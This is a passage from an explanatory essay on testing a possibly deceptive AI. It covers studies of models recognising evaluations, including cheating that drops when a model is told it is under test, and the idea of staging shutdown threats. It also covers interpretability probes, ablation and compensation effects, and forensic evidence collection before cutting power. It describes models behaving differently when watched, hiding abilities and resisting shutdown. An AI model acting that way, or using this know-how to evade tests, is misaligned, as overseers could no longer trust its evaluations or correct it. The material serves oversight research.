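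Researchers measure how well models recognise tests in several ways, and the figures differ widely. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI systems at work came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

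These figures show how well models can recognise a test when someone asks, but a model may not consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on recognition, assuming that models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption, and it is questionable for a model suspected of deception. Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

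On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of whether models recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested. Its researchers compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning included mentions of being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, so these mentions sometimes appear when there is no test.

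All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How they interpreted the test's purpose seemed to matter. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

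A model that suspects a shutdown is staged could make the same kind of mistake. It might think the examiners want to see whether it obeys, whether it protects its task or whether it can spot an impostor giving orders. Its response would then partly reflect its guess about them. The study also suggests that the machine in the opening case, which does badly whenever a question looks like part of a test, may have innocently misjudged what its examiners want. But the OpenAI study measured respect for warnings, and a gap in ability could have other causes.

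Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. A reviewer with access to the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, examined records of automated safety tests. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), in 43 per cent of the records the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a choice, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic says the model's behaviour in the real world is harder to predict because it so often treats situations as tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

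cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not say whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Operators would need to know this to estimate how often a deceiver stays calm.

A small experiment suggests that Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task on which it tended to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative because the work took a couple of days and used an unusually obvious cue. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites contrary evidence from open-weight models, where adding or removing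 written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.

The evidence is mixed enough that an inconclusive verdict may be the honest one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### Making the test more informative

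A surprise shutdown threat would reveal more, because a deceiver that believes the threat has more reason to respond to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a deceiver protests against half the threats it believes and none that it recognises as tests, that harmless machines protest 1 per cent of the time, and that the initial probability that the machine is a deceiver is 10 per cent.

| Share of tests the deceiver recognises | Chance that it protests | Suspicion after calm | Suspicion after a protest |
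|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 25% | 7.8% | 74% |
| 10% | 45% | 5.8% | 83% |

Better disguise makes a protest much stronger evidence. Calm remains fairly weak evidence even in the last row, because this deceiver ignores half the threats it believes.

A fake shutdown threat is hard to disguise. OpenAI warns that models detect inconsistencies in the simulated replies of software tools, even in tests built from real conversations, and that an environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next. Operators could avoid some of this problem by using real shutdowns. Most machines need maintenance, so operators could toss a coin before each planned shutdown to decide whether to announce it, then compare the machine's behaviour in the hours before announced and unannounced shutdowns. Over enough shutdowns, a consistent difference would probably be due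 to the announcement. The machine might still suspect that people were watching.

A true threat of shutdown also gives a dangerous machine a reason to act and time to do so. Cautious operators would cut its network links first, but a machine that detects this may not react because it has no means to resist, so the precaution makes the test safer but less realistic. Uuk and colleagues suggest more generally that responsible experiments on the most dangerous properties may never be very realistic.

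The operators could replace the invented probabilities with measured ones by testing comparison machines. They could make the same announcement to ordinary models of the same type and count the protests. In 500 trials, a rate of 1 per cent would produce about 5 protests and a rate of 5 per cent about 25, so the operators could usually distinguish the two rates. To measure how often deceptive machines protest, they would need machines they knew to be deceptive.

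Researchers can build approximations of models that recognise tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained not to mention tests in its reasoning. It can still recognise tests from ordinary cues, and it produces a marker when it does. Researchers can therefore check whether a detection method finds recognition that the model does not put into words. But a model trained to hide something may hide it differently from one that developed the habit by itself.

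A machine's internal states, which represent its information or plans, could show whether it believed the shutdown threat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six, clearly better than chance but far from perfectly.

Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the ten most prominent words were ones like "false" and "mistaken". The average count was 0.534 just after a small Qwen model read a false statement, compared with 0.007 after a true one. If operators announced a shutdown and saw a similar rise, they would have reason to think that the machine didn't believe them, and its calm would be weak evidence of how it would react to a shutdown it believed was coming.

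A low count would be weaker evidence, because the method might miss disbelief that took another form. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model normally do not have. And a model could believe a threat without wanting to avoid it. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tries to study wanting more directly by looking for an internal pattern associated with self-preservation and comparing it with how models misbehave under threat. Even if the two matched closely, the pattern might accompany the misbehaviour without causing it. To find out, researchers would have to change or remove the pattern (a form of ablation) and see whether the behaviour changed too.

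## What damaging parts of a machine reveals

Researchers who ablate part of a model in software can restore it. Operators with access only to the hardware might try something cruder, such as breaking a component or cutting an internal cable and watching what fails. If the machine in the opening case began to do well on tests after losing a chip, they might think they had found the part responsible for hiding its abilities.

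### Inferring function from damage

Neurologists have long studied the brain by observing the effects of damaged areas, called lesions. If patients with a lesion in one area cannot speak but still recognise faces, that area is probably necessary for speech. The case is stronger if patients with a lesion elsewhere can speak but cannot recognise faces. Without the second group, speech might be the harder task, which any damage would impair.

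Lesions can show which parts contribute to a task and which are merely active during it. If the task fails when someone removes a part and works again when they put it back, the part must have contributed.

A part can be necessary for a behaviour without representing it. Cutting a radio's power lead stops the music, for example, but the lead only supplies power. Other components may matter only because they keep time or carry signals between parts.

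In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in various places. She picks out the few with faulty video and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

### The microprocessor experiment

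Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors (electronic switches) connect, which made it possible to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

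Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They disabled one simulated transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then started each game. If the system never drew the game's first frame, they counted that game as lost.

| Games lost | Number of transistors | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
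| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game are the easiest to misinterpret, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any game might use. One game may need a particular operation before its first frame while the other two do not, and the result might change with a fourth game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

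Several other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical analysis of all the transistors together identified the chip's clock and the signal that distinguishes memory reads from writes. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information, and that more data would not have solved the problem.

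Neuroscientists could object that brains are noisier and far more parallel than processors, and that they evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, which are more complicated. The objection matters less for a suspect computer, which also runs on processors.

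Another objection is that starting a whole game is too broad a test. If the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition, the lesions might have shown which transistors performed it. Jonas and Kording agree that lesion studies would be much more meaningful if researchers could control exactly what code the chip was running. Operators of a suspect machine could therefore test one narrow task at a time.

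Lesions gave a misleading answer even to the narrow question of where Donkey Kong is. The game was in the data that the chip read from memory, and the same transistors ran all three games. This weakens another possible defence of lesion studies, that the paper sets too high a standard. That standard is an account of the chip's whole organisation, from single transistors up to the units that store numbers and do arithmetic, while operators may only want to know whether their machine is hiding something.

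### Why broken hardware says less about a neural network

A neural network's weights, like the games, are data that a chip loads. But in a brain, the connections that store what a person has learned are part of the tissue, so an injury can destroy some of that learning.

Suppose the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier examples has 80 layers, the successive stages of calculation that turn a text into a prediction of the next word. It runs on eight chips, each holding ten layers, or 25 gigabytes of weights. If operators break the fifth chip, the sixth receives no input, so the program normally stops with an error and the machine can no longer translate French, add numbers or do anything else. Cutting the cable between the two chips would have the same effect. As with the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game, the operators can't tell from the failure what the fifth chip was doing.

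They then install a spare chip, which loads the same 25 gigabytes, and the model works as before. A large provider's software may switch to a spare chip automatically, or send requests to another server while the first is out of use. If a provider with a hundred servers loses one, its capacity falls by about 1 per cent and users may wait slightly longer. Breaking the chip reduces the available computing power without removing any particular belief or goal from the model.

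In unusual cases, the damage is more like a brain lesion: a chip might keep running but produce wrong numbers, or the software might carry on without the missing layers. The model's behaviour would then change, but the damage would affect an arbitrary mixture of functions, because engineers divide a model among chips to balance memory and speed, not to keep related functions together. If the machine's test scores rose afterwards, the operators could not tell whether the damage had stopped the model from hiding its ability or had disturbed it in some other way. They could run a much better experiment by disabling chosen layers in software on an undamaged machine, then restoring them and trying again.

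### Networks that compensate

Even exact software ablations can mislead researchers, because other parts of a network may make up for the missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, they studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer, a layer that moves information between words, with output from unrelated texts. Later layers then changed what they contributed, which made up for about 70 per cent of the loss when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model.

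McGrath and colleagues were surprised that the model could cope with missing parts, since its developers had not trained it to and it would never lose parts in ordinary use. They conjecture that parts might occasionally fail during training, which would favour networks that can manage without them.

The effect is unreliable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes. They found compensation in every family, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between texts, sometimes exceeding the ablated head's original effect.

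*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ablation can badly understate a part's importance. The experiments used GPT-2 small, an older model whose handling of one kind of sentence is well understood. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Much of the signal for that name comes from three attention heads. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups along with the three main heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

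Backups are easy to dismiss when tested one at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in an intact model may be unable to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They instead remove the main heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than it did before. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model.

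This works only if researchers already know which parts to remove first. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, no better than guessing. Trying every combination would be slow, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and modern models have far more. A computer can test many combinations in software, but operators who physically broke the parts would need a new machine for each test.

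#### Repair or counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes "self-repair" to parts of a network that already push against the main signal in the undamaged model. When researchers remove that signal, the opposition weakens with it, so the output changes less than expected. On this account, the network is not reacting to the damage, although the word "self-repair" suggests that it is.

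They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Rather than simply deleting the main signal, they adjusted its strength, *λ*, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). For most later parts, the contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

*E* = *a* + *gλ*

Here *a* is what the part contributes without the signal, and *g* is its fixed response to the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 1 and *g* is −3. In the intact model, the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which reduces support for the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 1 and seems to be compensating for the loss, although *a* and *g* haven't changed.

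Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in this way. In 52 of them *g* was negative, so they acted as counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. But Ahmad and colleagues chose parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, and the line held only while the signal stayed within its normal range. The rule may therefore not explain every case of compensation.

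A suspect machine could keep working after operators damaged it without having noticed the attack. A fixed counterweight inside it would compensate for the damage automatically, much as one end of a seesaw drops when somebody gets off the other. Operators might mistake this for the machine protecting itself.

Networks do not always compensate. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four models handle the difference between living and non-living things. After the connections that seemed responsible were removed, a second search with the same method found no strong, compact backup in any of the models, though the paper notes that one might still exist in a more spread-out form. When ablating a part changes nothing, researchers therefore have to consider compensation but cannot assume it.

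### Changing internal activity directly

Researchers can learn more by replacing one concept a model represents with another than by only removing parts. Removing a part usually lets them predict that something will fail, but many kinds of damage can cause the same failure. Replacing a concept lets them predict a particular new answer, which is much less likely to appear by accident.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word then or later. They could look for these patterns while the model ran, and add, remove or swap them.

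In one test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

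The model seems to use "ant" to work out "6". Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging intermediate concepts, such as the animal, took effect earlier than exchanging answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

They also removed the ten strongest of these patterns at each point in the text, across a range of layers. Claude could still classify the mood of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero when they removed the patterns across the widest range of layers. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text. Anthropic's summary says the model still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order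 cognitive functions".

Gurnee and colleagues report that patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside the model during some safety tests, and that removing them could bring out harmful behaviour the model had otherwise not shown. A similar experiment might help the operators in the opening case learn whether their machine does badly on tests because it recognises them. It would still need controls, since removing a pattern might disturb the model in other ways, and a change in behaviour would not prove that the model had been deceiving anyone.

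#### What the method can miss

The patterns cover only part of what a model represents, accounting for at most a tenth of the variation in its internal activity. Each corresponds to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, so a plan that takes several words to describe might not appear clearly. Gurnee and colleagues expect their method to capture the underlying structure only approximately.

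A model can also use information that the method doesn't find. When Claude continued passages whose lines all had a similar length, it broke its own lines in about the right place. It needed some measure of line length to do this, but almost no number patterns appeared. They appeared when the researchers asked it to state the length. Exchanging these patterns then changed the number Claude stated, but not where it broke its lines. If a machine represented a harmful goal the way Claude tracked line length, a search for suspicious words might miss it.

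Changing a concept in one place may also leave it active elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was answering questions about a Spanish passage, Claude called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Anthropic studied its own models, so outside checks matter. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses the company invited from experts, including the neuroscientists whose theory inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they wrote after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, while the report was still changing partly in response to their questions. This is useful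 scrutiny, but not an independent repetition of the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and finds that the work settles nothing about whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The operators could use this approach only if they had the model's weights and equipment that let them read and change its internal activity as it ran. A copy of the weights on an isolated computer would be better than the original machine, because they could repeat each test and undo each change. But to study what the suspect machine was doing on a particular day, they would also need a record of what it had been working on, which a sudden power cut might erase.

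### What a power cut destroys

Investigators of computer break-ins have faced this problem for decades. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, advise them to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever would disappear soonest. They give a typical order:

1. The processor's own small stores of data
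2. Working memory, the list of running programs and the tables that record network connections
3. Temporary files
4. Disks
5. Logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. The physical arrangement of the equipment and network
7. Archived copies

They also advise against shutting down the computer until evidence collection is complete, because much of the evidence may be lost and an intruder may have changed the shutdown process to destroy more. Cutting the power avoids that process but still erases working memory.

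The guidelines are for ordinary computers, but the same order makes sense for an AI server. The table shows what the operators would lose if they cut the power before copying anything.

| Evidence | After a power cut | Whether operators could get it back |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | Lost | Largely, if they have the exact text it was processing and the same weights |
| Conversations and agent notes not yet saved | Lost | Only if another machine recorded them |
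| Running programs and open connections | Lost | Partly, from network records elsewhere |
| Weights, saved notes and saved logs | Kept | Not necessary, unless the drive is encrypted and nobody else has the key |
| Records on other machines | Kept | Not necessary |

A language model differs most from an ordinary program in the first row. If the operators have the weights and the text the model has processed, including its own output, they can run that text through the model again and obtain nearly the same internal activity, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A complete transcript is therefore valuable evidence, and even a long one may take up less than a megabyte.

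Copying all the working memory would take much longer than copying the transcript, which would take a fraction of a second. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes. At 2 gigabytes per second, copying that would take 5 minutes and 20 seconds, long enough for an agent that acts every five seconds to take another 64 actions.

Operators do not always have to choose between stopping the machine and recording the evidence. They can copy the memory after cutting the network links, or after pausing the program if they trust the software that pauses it. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting the machine can trigger a hidden program that wipes evidence. This risk is a reason to keep logs elsewhere, but it does not usually justify leaving a dangerous machine connected.

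If the machine is doing serious harm and nobody can isolate it quickly, the operators should cut the power and accept the loss. Once the machine can no longer affect anything outside the room, waiting a few minutes is usually worthwhile. The guidelines allow this judgement, since administrators are not expected to follow them rigidly in every incident.

Several of their other rules also suit a suspect machine. Investigators should not trust the programs already on it, so they should bring their own tools on media it cannot alter. They should collect evidence before analysing it, and work on a duplicate of the first copy so that the first stays untouched. An operator who starts by breaking parts ignores this advice and may destroy the only record of what the machine was doing.

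The best time to start recording a machine's activity is before anyone suspects it. If another computer that the machine cannot change records every input, output and tool request as it happens, operators can cut the power at once and lose much less information. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights and automatic records after a shutdown order, but they can preserve only records they have already made.
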